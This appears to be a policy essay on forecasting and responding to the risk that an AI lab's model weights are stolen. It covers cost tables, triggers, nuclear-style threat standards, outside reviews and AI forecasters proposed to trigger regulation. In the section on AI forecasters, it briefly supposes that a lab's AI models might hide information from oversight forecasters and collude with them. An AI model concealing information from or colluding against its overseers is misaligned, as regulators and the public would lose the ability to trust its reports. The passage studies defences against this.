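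Another assumption is that the company's spending doesn't affect the threat. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, added an attacker who keeps trying as long as another attempt is worth its cost. Suppose a theft is worth $1 billion to a state and each attempt costs $10 million. According to their formulas, if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the state makes about 22 attempts and has a 90% chance of getting the weights. If the lab halves the chance per attempt to 5%, the state makes about 32 attempts and still has an 80% chance. Below 1%, an attempt is no longer worth its cost, so the state gives up.

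In this model, modest security improvements achieve little, and the best plan can jump from spending almost nothing to spending enough to deter the attacker. Ebel and Mitra found that the best spending was generally well above Gordon and Loeb's 37% figure. The modeled attacker is unrealistic in some ways, since a spy agency doesn't count its gains in dollars and a failed attempt may alert the lab. But the jump is still a good reason not to apply the 37% rule to theft by a state.

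The best amount to spend also depends on timing. Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period with a constant threat. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that come in bursts. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends it to several periods and finds that a coming change in technology can lower the best amount to spend. Gekker and colleagues list tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights among their priorities. A lab that expected to have such hardware in two years might prefer a temporary defence to a building designed to last twenty years.

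### When the estimates run from 1% to 30%

If forecasters still disagree widely after the lab has combined their answers as well as it can, the lab should calculate the cost of each option across the whole range of estimates. Take the lab for which a theft would do $1 billion of harm and a $40 million sealed network would halve the chance of theft. Suppose that for $5 million a year it could instead buy a basic package that would prevent 30% of thefts through shorter access lists, limits on outgoing data and better monitoring. The sealed network also includes these controls. The table adds each option's yearly cost to the remaining expected loss, in millions of dollars.

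| Yearly chance of theft with no new measure | Do nothing | Basic package | Sealed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 12 | 45 |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 65 |
| 10% | 100 | 75 | 90 |
| 20% | 200 | 145 | 140 |
| 30% | 300 | 215 | 190 |

Doing nothing is cheapest if the chance of theft is below about 1.7%, the basic package is cheapest from there to 17.5%, and the network is cheapest above that. The network would be worth buying above 8% if the only alternative were doing nothing, but it costs $35 million more than the basic package and prevents only another 20% of thefts, which raises the threshold to 17.5%. Past cases suggested a chance of about 3% to 11%, and the basic package is the best choice throughout that range. A lab that considered only the network would have had to decide whether the chance was above 8%, which that range doesn't settle.

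The switching points depend just as much on the harm. If a theft would do $3 billion of harm instead of $1 billion, the network beats the basic package at any probability above 5.8%. The lab should therefore vary both the probability and the harm before it concludes that a decision is robust.

The basic package also limits the extra cost most if the lab's estimate is wrong. At worst, when the chance is 30%, it costs $25 million more than the best option. The network can cost $35 million more than the best option, and doing nothing can cost $110 million more. When the defender can't settle on one probability, Brown and Cox recommend the more cautious rule of picking the option with the smallest expected loss under the worst plausible probability. With 30% as the worst case, the lab would choose the network, even if only one forecaster believes the 30%.

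Their rule makes sense if a mistake could be catastrophic, or if an attacker can find out which probability is right and exploit it. But whoever sets the top of the range effectively makes the decision. A lab that wants the lowest expected cost can use the average of its beliefs, because the costs in the table rise linearly with the chance of theft. If the average is 12%, the basic package has an expected cost of $89 million and the network $100 million, however wide the range.

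### What further study is worth

The width of the range matters more when the lab decides whether to investigate further. Suppose the chance of theft is 30% if a foreign state has made the lab a priority target and 5% if it hasn't. The lab thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a priority target, so its average estimate of the chance of theft is 12.5%, and it plans to buy the basic package. If it is a priority target, that would be the wrong choice, because the network would be $25 million a year cheaper.

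A study that settled the question for certain would save $25 million in the 30% of cases where the lab is a priority target. It is therefore worth 0.3 × $25 million, or $7.5 million, for each year the decision lasts. The lab shouldn't pay more than that for any study.

Real studies make mistakes. Suppose an intelligence assessment gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. It has a 24% chance of correctly identifying the lab as a priority target, which saves $25 million, and a 14% chance of wrongly identifying it as one, in which case the lab wastes $25 million on a network it doesn't need. The assessment is worth (0.24 − 0.14) × $25 million, or $2.5 million. If it were right only 70% of the time, both chances would be 21% and it would be worth nothing, even though it contained real information. Brown and Cox point out that this is true of any study that can't move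 the estimate past a switching point.

A study also takes time. If the lab leaves its weights unprotected for six months while it waits, it could easily lose more than the $2.5 million. It should buy the basic package first, since that is a good choice over most of the range, and then study the case for the network.

### Triggers

A lab can agree in advance on how it will respond if the estimate rises, at least for decisions it can make quickly. It might start a security review whenever the estimated yearly chance of theft by a state exceeds 5%, and stop copying weights to new sites whenever it exceeds 15%. Setting these thresholds forces managers to discuss the downsides of a response before they are under pressure to avoid it.

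The lab should base the levels on the costs of the actions. Suppose stopping new copies would cost $3.4 million a month in lost computing power and cut the chance of theft by a quarter while it lasted. If a theft would do $1 billion of harm, the halt is worth its cost when the monthly chance of theft is above 1.36%, or about 15% a year. A review costs much less, so the lab can start one at a lower level and accept some false alarms.

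Estimates change even when the threat stays the same, because forecasters' accuracy varies from day to day and the panel's membership changes. Suppose the true risk is 13%, and each quarterly estimate misses it by a random amount with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Each estimate then has a 25% chance of exceeding 15%. If the errors are independent, the lab has a 69% chance of halting copies at least once in a year even though the risk stayed at 13%.

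Requiring two estimates in a row above 15% lowers the chance of a false halt to about 16%, but it also delays a halt that the lab needs. If the right figure is 17%, a rule that requires only one estimate above 15% triggers a halt within two quarters about 94% of the time, compared with 56% for the two-in-a-row rule. A lab could use the stricter rule for disruptive actions and a single estimate for minor ones. It could also bring the panel back after two weeks instead of waiting for the next quarter.

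It also helps to set a lower threshold for ending an action than for starting it. A lab that stops copying weights at 15% and resumes only below 10% won't keep reversing itself as the estimate moves between 14% and 16%. Some events, such as finding an intruder on a server that holds weights, should trigger a halt without any forecast.

Estimates near a trigger can be biased as well as noisy. A forecaster who thinks a halt would be a mistake can prevent it by answering 14% instead of 16%. If estimates cluster just below the lab's triggers, the lab should suspect that forecasters are adjusting their answers to prevent the action.

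### Naming an attacker instead

In nuclear security, a regulator describes an attacker, called the design basis threat, and the operator builds its defences to match. This mostly avoids the kind of calculation above. The description covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued its first one for power plants in the late 1970s. RAND's levels can serve the same purpose for AI labs. A lab that aims for SL4 must be able to stop most OC4 operations, whether or not anyone has launched one.

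One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to guess a foreign government's intentions. IAEA (2021), guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, warns regulators to be careful about excluding a highly capable attacker just because it seems to lack a motive. It also suggests considering a design basis threat even for less dangerous sites if the evidence about attackers is inadequate. On this view, uncertainty about the probability is a reason to use a fixed standard.

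Engineers can also test their defences against a specified attacker, though nobody can run a comparable test of whether the yearly chance of theft is 4% or 8%. *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes mock attacks that each plant was to face every three years instead of every eight. The tests exposed weaknesses that plants could then fix. In one test the auditors observed, the guards may have learned of the plan beforehand, which could also happen in a lab's red-team exercise.

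The strongest support comes from the National Research Council. Congress had asked whether probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates risk from the probabilities of events, could improve the security of US nuclear weapons. The Council advised against using it to design that security because it found no comprehensive basis for identifying the strategies an attacker might use or estimating their chances of success. The Council was considering physical attacks rather than the protection of secret files, but its objection applies at least as well to spies who can choose whether to exploit an employee, a supplier or a software flaw.

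A fixed standard may also be harder to evade. A manager who doesn't want to pay for a sealed network can argue an estimate down from 9% to 7% without anyone being able to prove him wrong, but he would find it harder to deny that a red team had taken the file out of the building.

### Someone still has to choose the attacker

People can also argue about what attacker to assume, as happened when the US nuclear regulator revised its design basis threat after September 11. Its staff first proposed a list of weapons based on intelligence about terrorists. According to GAO, the nuclear industry objected that some would be prohibitively expensive to defend against, and the staff dropped some of them. Officials attributed this to further analysis rather than the objections. The commissioners then left out two more weapons that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use. They based this decision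 on what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to stop, but had no explicit criteria for what was reasonable.

GAO recommended that the commissioners develop such criteria, though officials had objected that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. According to the follow-up record for GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2007 rule implemented the recommendation. The record lists changes such as adding cyberattacks and attacks by boat to the threat, but no limit on what a plant should have to spend.

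The choice of attacker therefore involved judgements about likelihood and cost, but nobody had to state them as numbers. The IAEA acknowledges in its guidance that caution will tend to raise the capabilities a regulator assumes, while weighing costs against benefits might lower them. The National Research Council concluded that no method could determine how much risk to accept, and left that decision to the government.

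The main difficulty in applying the US standard for nuclear power plants to AI labs is that it excludes attacks by foreign governments. A 1967 rule, written with Cuba in mind, exempts plants from defending themselves against an "enemy of the United States". The IAEA likewise expects governments to take the lead against attackers too strong for an operator. A lab that copied this arrangement would rely mainly on its own government to prevent theft by foreign states, so it would need to know that the government had accepted that responsibility.

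The lab also has to choose a date for reaching SL4, because a promise to reach it "eventually" leaves out the cost of delay. Suppose the $200 million measure in the earlier example takes the lab from SL3 to SL4 and costs $400 million a year once slower research is included. Postponing it by a year saves $400 million but leaves the chance of theft at 10% instead of 4%. If a theft would do $10 billion of harm, the delay adds $600 million of expected loss.

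### Using both

A lab can use forecasts to decide which attackers to defend against, then build to a fixed standard. Suppose going from SL4 to SL5 would cost another $2 billion a year and cut the annual chance of theft from 4% to 1%. The upgrade would break even if a theft did about $67 billion of harm ($2 billion divided by 0.03). A lab that expects $10 billion of harm should stop at SL4, while a government that expects $200 billion should want SL5 and be ready to help pay for it. The two can then debate how much harm a theft would do, which is more useful than debating whether SL5 is excessive.

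Once the lab has chosen a level, its engineers should build and test against the named attacker until the lab formally names a different one. They shouldn't weaken a control because the latest estimate fell from 6% to 5%. The US nuclear regulator reviews the threat twice a year, but by 2006 it had revised its standard for power plants only twice, first after a truck bomb and a vehicle intrusion in 1993 and then after September 11. AI changes faster, so a lab may need to revise its standard more often. A large change in the forecast or a new kind of attack would be a good reason to revise it.

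Forecasts remain useful for decisions that the standard doesn't settle, such as which improvement to make first, whether to delay training until it is ready, and how much to spend on limiting the damage from attackers above the chosen level. They can also help labs design buildings that will last many years. The IAEA suggests that new facilities may need protection against a stronger attacker than the current threat justifies, because upgrades after opening can cost more. If walls and cabling for SL5 would add $50 million to a new data centre now but $300 million later, building them now is cheaper on average if the lab thinks the chance of needing them is more than one in six.

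## Running the process inside a lab

An estimate that can hold up a release or add $40 million to a budget gives people a reason to influence it. A lab can limit this by dividing the work so that nobody who gains from a particular answer is able to set it:

| Job | Who does it | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Commission the forecast | A board committee, or an executive who runs neither security nor releases | The full result |
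| Supply evidence | Security engineers, insider-threat staff, AI researchers, hired testers | Their own part |
| Run the round | A coordinator who makes no forecast | Everything |
| Estimate | Eight to twelve people, some from outside, whose pay and budgets don't depend on the answer | The evidence and one another's unnamed answers |
| Decide | The chief executive and whoever owns the budget or the release | The result, the range and the main reasons |
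| Check | An auditor or outside reviewer who reports to the board | Everything |

The panel treats the security engineers' estimates of the attack steps as evidence and can depart from them. The manager of a planned release can also tell the panel what a delay would cost, which is relevant to the decision but not to how likely a theft is.

Even a minority of forecasters with a stake in the answer can change the lab's decision. Suppose eight of ten forecasters put the yearly chance of theft at 16%, and two whose product would suffer from a halt give a lower but plausible 10%. The average is 14.8%, just under the 15% at which the lab in the earlier example stops copying weights to new sites.

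Decision-makers should be able to act against the forecast but not edit it. An executive who thinks 16% is too high can record a different figure, with reasons, next to the panel's.

Anthropic's procedure for its Risk Reports separates some of these jobs. Its experts draft the report and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide both whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the model. This is a weak point because someone who wants to go ahead can declare the assessment adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report and the criticism, but usually only after the decision. The board and the trust must both approve the report before the decision if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other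 companies' models pose anyway.

### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where the cold had stiffened the rubber seals. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA staff's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

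The shuttle's flight record could not have settled who was right. All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, which was almost certain if the managers were right but also 79% likely if the engineers were. The record therefore favoured the managers by only about 1.3 to 1. By the time NASA retired the shuttle, it had lost two of 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Asking for reasons would have been much quicker. A safety officer had reviewed nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets and that special care might bring the figure slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials argued that the shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. That figure was a goal, and no count of past flights supported it.

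Feynman found one of these gaps by asking three engineers and their manager to write down, separately, the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all answered around 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it, and when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000.

The warning about the seals also never reached the officials with the final say over the launch. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers conferred and withdrew the recommendation.

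Nobody had given them two conditional forecasts, one for launching the next morning and one for waiting. The statistician Siddhartha Dalal and two colleagues later made such forecasts using only data from before the accident. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic seal failure at the launch temperature of 31°F, and at least 2% at 60°F.

In a lab's elicitation round, private first estimates and written reasons serve the same purpose as Feynman's slips of paper, but the coordinator should also report the answers by group. If a lab's engineers put the chance of theft at 12% and its executives put it at 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds is about 1%. A board that saw only the 1% would miss the most important finding, which is that the engineers' estimate is 120 times the executives'. Any forecaster should also be able to send a dissent, in their own words, directly to the decision-maker.

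### Betting inside the organisation

Some organisations have tried to bypass their hierarchies with internal prediction markets. Staff trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Google opened one in 2005, in which employees bet a play currency, exchangeable for raffle tickets, on questions such as whether a product would launch on time.

The economists Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third company they did not name. The markets' forecasts had squared errors up to 25% smaller than those of the companies' own experts. But Google's traders, especially new employees, were too optimistic about the company, and more so on days when its share price rose. An earlier study of the same market found that people who sat within a few feet of one another tended to trade alike, so ten traders who sat together provided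 less information than ten who traded independently. The biases generally shrank as traders gained experience.

The US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on a classified network from about 2010 to 2020. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared its forecasts with intelligence reports on the same questions and found the market more accurate. The reports rarely gave numbers, though, so analysts had to infer probabilities from them. David Mandel objected that this added errors, which made the reports look less accurate than they were. The market may well have been better, but the comparison can't show by how much.

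There is little public evidence that either market changed an important decision. Researchers who interviewed people involved with the intelligence market found that it never became a normal part of how the agencies produced analysis, mainly for bureaucratic reasons.

A market in weight theft also couldn't pay out on a theft that nobody discovered, and it would give traders little reason to correct a small probability. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% and sees a contract that pays $100 priced at $3 has to tie up $97 for a year to make an average profit of $2. Worse, an employee who had bet on a theft would gain by leaving a security flaw unfixed. A lab would do better to run markets on questions that resolve within weeks and that no trader can easily influence, such as whether an outside test will find a flaw in a new login system.

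### What to keep secret

A full theft forecast lists the routes into the lab and the chance of stopping an attacker on each one, so it would be almost as useful to a spy as a map of the network. It can also end up in court. In US negligence cases, judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. The expected-loss table in the previous section contains that comparison, and a plaintiff could use it. A lab that didn't buy a $5 million security package will have to explain why if the table shows that the package would prevent an average of $30 million of harm a year.

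Lawyers may therefore advise executives not to write the estimate down. But then nobody can check it or learn from it, and a company that never estimated an obvious danger can look careless too. Having lawyers commission the work may protect some documents from disclosure, but not reliably. In 2020 a US court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on its data breach, although the bank claimed the report was privileged. A record of what the lab did about the estimate, and why it rejected other measures, is better protection.

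If a lab keeps an estimate entirely secret, investors, regulators and most employees can't tell whether it came from careful analysis or whether a manager made it up just before a launch.

Most of the danger in publishing a theft forecast comes from the estimates for individual steps, not the total. An attacker learns little from a lab's 6% estimate of its yearly chance of theft, but a great deal from knowing that the lab has a 0.1% chance per day of noticing a slow transfer out of a particular cluster. A lab can therefore publish the total, the method, the date and the kinds of people who made the estimate, and keep the step estimates private. If several labs did this, thieves might pick the one with the highest figure. A published range, such as 3% to 10%, would tell them less and still be clearer than "low".

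A lab can also prove that it didn't rewrite a secret forecast. It publishes only a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character. Years later, the lab can show the file to an auditor, who recomputes the code and checks it against the published one. The file should include a long random string so that nobody can work out the contents by trying likely numbers.

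Readers of a redacted report mainly need to know whether the missing parts matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence near the top that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. A lab could ask its own reviewer to make the same statement about a theft forecast.

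Boards need more detail than the public does, including the individual estimates and a summary of the weakest steps, because they may have to overrule the executives. A government that might help protect the weights needs to know those steps too. But any written copy could be stolen, and hackers have reportedly breached US agencies, so the lab should brief the government in person and leave no documents.

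### Reviewers with access

When security reviews rated Anthropic at or just below SL3, the company replied that RAND had not seen its internal systems. A reviewer who has seen those systems is harder to dismiss and may also reach a different conclusion.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But examples missing from the public version gave them a lower opinion of one safeguard than the public evidence did, and they thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. A reader of the public report could have agreed that the risk was low but misjudged how long it would stay low as those abilities grew. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the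 review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion during the company's check.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The review also noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had used as evidence. A lab that polls its own staff about theft would face the same difficulty.

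Anthropic has since widened access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. It can still require them to redact sensitive findings.

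METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first large result under these terms. The reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The reviewers saw far more than in the earlier review, but the public saw less of the evidence they relied on and has to take more on trust.

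A theft reviewer could narrow that gap without revealing anything useful to a thief, by making one estimate from the public report and another after reading the full file. If the figures are 4% and 5%, the redactions hardly matter. If they are 4% and 12%, the public report is misleading, and the lab should correct it even if it can't explain why.

The choice of reviewer matters as much as the access. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of AI models can go wrong, hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. When the risk is theft, the reviewers should also include people who have broken into networks or caught spies, because someone excellent at testing models may never have investigated an insider.

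Reviewers can become targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for querying public models, and that in May they systematically probed its public-facing systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Someone reviewing a lab's theft forecasts should read the file on the lab's machines and not take a copy.

### AI forecasters that trigger regulation

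*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor, rather than the labs, run several AI forecasters with read-only access to every frontier lab's code, training runs and research notes. Each forecaster would separately estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the lab carried on as planned. If the estimated risk rose above a set level, the regulator would pause the lab's frontier development and human auditors would investigate. The lab could resume once the estimated risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

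The plan, dated June 2026, deals mainly with biological disasters and AI that improves itself, but the same AI forecasters could estimate the probability of model-weight theft. They would have access to logs that no outside panel has, and could update their estimates far more often than people can. Abaluck wants them to demonstrate their accuracy first on frequent events, such as model release dates and minor security incidents, with human superforecasters working alongside them until the AI forecasts are as good as the human ones.

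A forecasting system that can read every lab's files would itself be the best target in the industry for weight theft. Abaluck would run the forecasters in secure environments with no outgoing connections, and release only the probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Keeping a separate copy inside each lab would be safer still, because one breach couldn't expose two companies.

A lab that fears a pause might hide information from the forecasters. Its AI models might do the same, and they could also collude with the forecasters. Abaluck proposes using forecasting models from different developers without telling the lab which ones, auditing whether the forecasters get complete information, and punishing deliberate concealment with fines, loss of permission to train and, in some cases, prosecution. Auditors could test the first two measures by planting a fake incident in the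 logs and checking whether the forecasts rise.

False alarms are another likely failure. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of several risks. If each of five forecasts has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold by mistake and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 23%. The regulator would have to take this combined chance into account when setting the threshold. The proposal doesn't specify a threshold, except to say that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would call for immediate action.

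A pause is also the wrong response to theft because it stops the lab from making new weights but doesn't protect those already on its servers. Abaluck accepts that a forecast based on current plans can show that something must be done without showing what. The lab should therefore specify a separate response for a theft trigger, such as deleting spare copies of the weights and giving fewer people access.

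### Separating the story from the price

The AI forecasters in that plan can only estimate the risk of disasters that someone has already described. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more of them. One group writes a detailed story of a disaster, and insurance underwriters then estimate its probability and cost. The organisers add the result to their overall estimate, publish it and order another story.

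The idea comes from the US terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specifies the hour, the amount of explosive and the wind speed.

The mathematics shows what an analyst loses by working only from past events. Suppose a kind of disaster happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, and the analyst has a probability π of thinking of it unaided. The analyst then underestimates the expected yearly loss by an average of

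(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

If theft through a compromised supplier happens at a rate of 0.02 a year and would do $10 billion of harm, the expected harm is $200 million a year. An analyst who has a 25% chance of thinking of it will underestimate expected harm by an average of 0.75 × $200 million, or $150 million a year.

Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is meant to restrain panic. People who have spent weeks on a frightening story tend to believe it, while an underwriter can call it vivid but very unlikely. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the process can make things worse if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers.

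The terrorism exercise is a limited precedent because insurers mainly estimate losses in it. It doesn't show that they can estimate how often attacks will happen. That is the harder part for weight theft, because insurers have no record of claims. Underwriters who only fill in a questionnaire also lose nothing if they are wrong. The lab could ask several underwriters to answer independently, or buy a small policy from one, though the policy would pay out only on thefts that somebody discovers.

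Each detail added to a story makes it less likely but easier to believe. A bribed night technician at one named data centre is less likely than a bribed employee anywhere, but readers may well give the technician the higher probability. The underwriters should first estimate the probability of the broad category, then decide what share of it the story represents. This also keeps the lab from counting the same risk ten times when the writers produce ten stories about technicians.

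Publishing the stories would be a mistake in this case. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that malicious actors might learn from them and that some speculation may have to stay private. A lab could publish the categories and prices but keep the stories private.

### Does anyone act on forecasts?

The Forecasting Research Institute says that its work has informed frontier AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities, and that it has advised senior US national security officials. It says confidentiality prevents it from sharing many of the details. Critics of spending on forecasting reply that people can consult a forecast without changing a decision because of it, and that a changed decision isn't necessarily a better one. They think influence that outsiders can't examine shouldn't count for much.

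The institute's chief executive largely accepts the point. He says the institute has shown its case studies mainly to its funders and left them to judge the value. He also says that fitting conditional forecasts to what decision-makers need is still a big challenge. In one of the few public examples, a modest one, the Persuasion Tournament's forecasters expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, which helped persuade the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to pay for better ones.

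The critics have the stronger case on the public evidence. Secrecy would keep outsiders from knowing whether forecasts had influenced a lab's decisions, so the lack of public examples doesn't show that forecasts are useless. But a lab has no good reason to assume that its own forecasts will change anything.

A lab can check with little effort whether forecasts change its decisions. Before the executives see a forecast, each writes down what they would do without it and what probability they have in mind. The coordinator later compares these notes with the decision. If 20 forecasts in two years changed three decisions, the lab can ask whether those three changes were worth the cost of all 20. If they changed none, it should ask different questions or stop commissioning forecasts. The executives have to write their notes first because people who have seen a forecast easily convince themselves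 that they would have made the same decision without it.

### Ten questions for a board member or auditor

| Question | Worrying answer |
|---|---|
| What exactly counts as theft, and does the figure include thefts nobody discovers? | "Model theft", with no written rules |
| Which decision would a different number change? | None |
| Who made the estimate, and what do they gain from it? | The team that wants the budget or the release |
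| What did each group say before anyone combined the answers? | Only the combined figure survives |
| Do past cases and the attack steps give similar results? | Nobody tried both, or they differ tenfold without explanation |
| How much would each proposed defence lower the chance, if attackers can switch routes? | The lab has only a figure for today's defences |
| Has anyone tried to get a dummy weights file out, and what did the forecasters predict? | No test, or predictions written afterwards |
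| What did the outside reviewer see, and did the hidden parts change the reviewer's estimate? | The reviewer saw only the public version |
| At what level does the lab act, and who has to act? | "We would discuss it" |
| What did the executives plan to do before they saw the forecast? | Nobody wrote it down |
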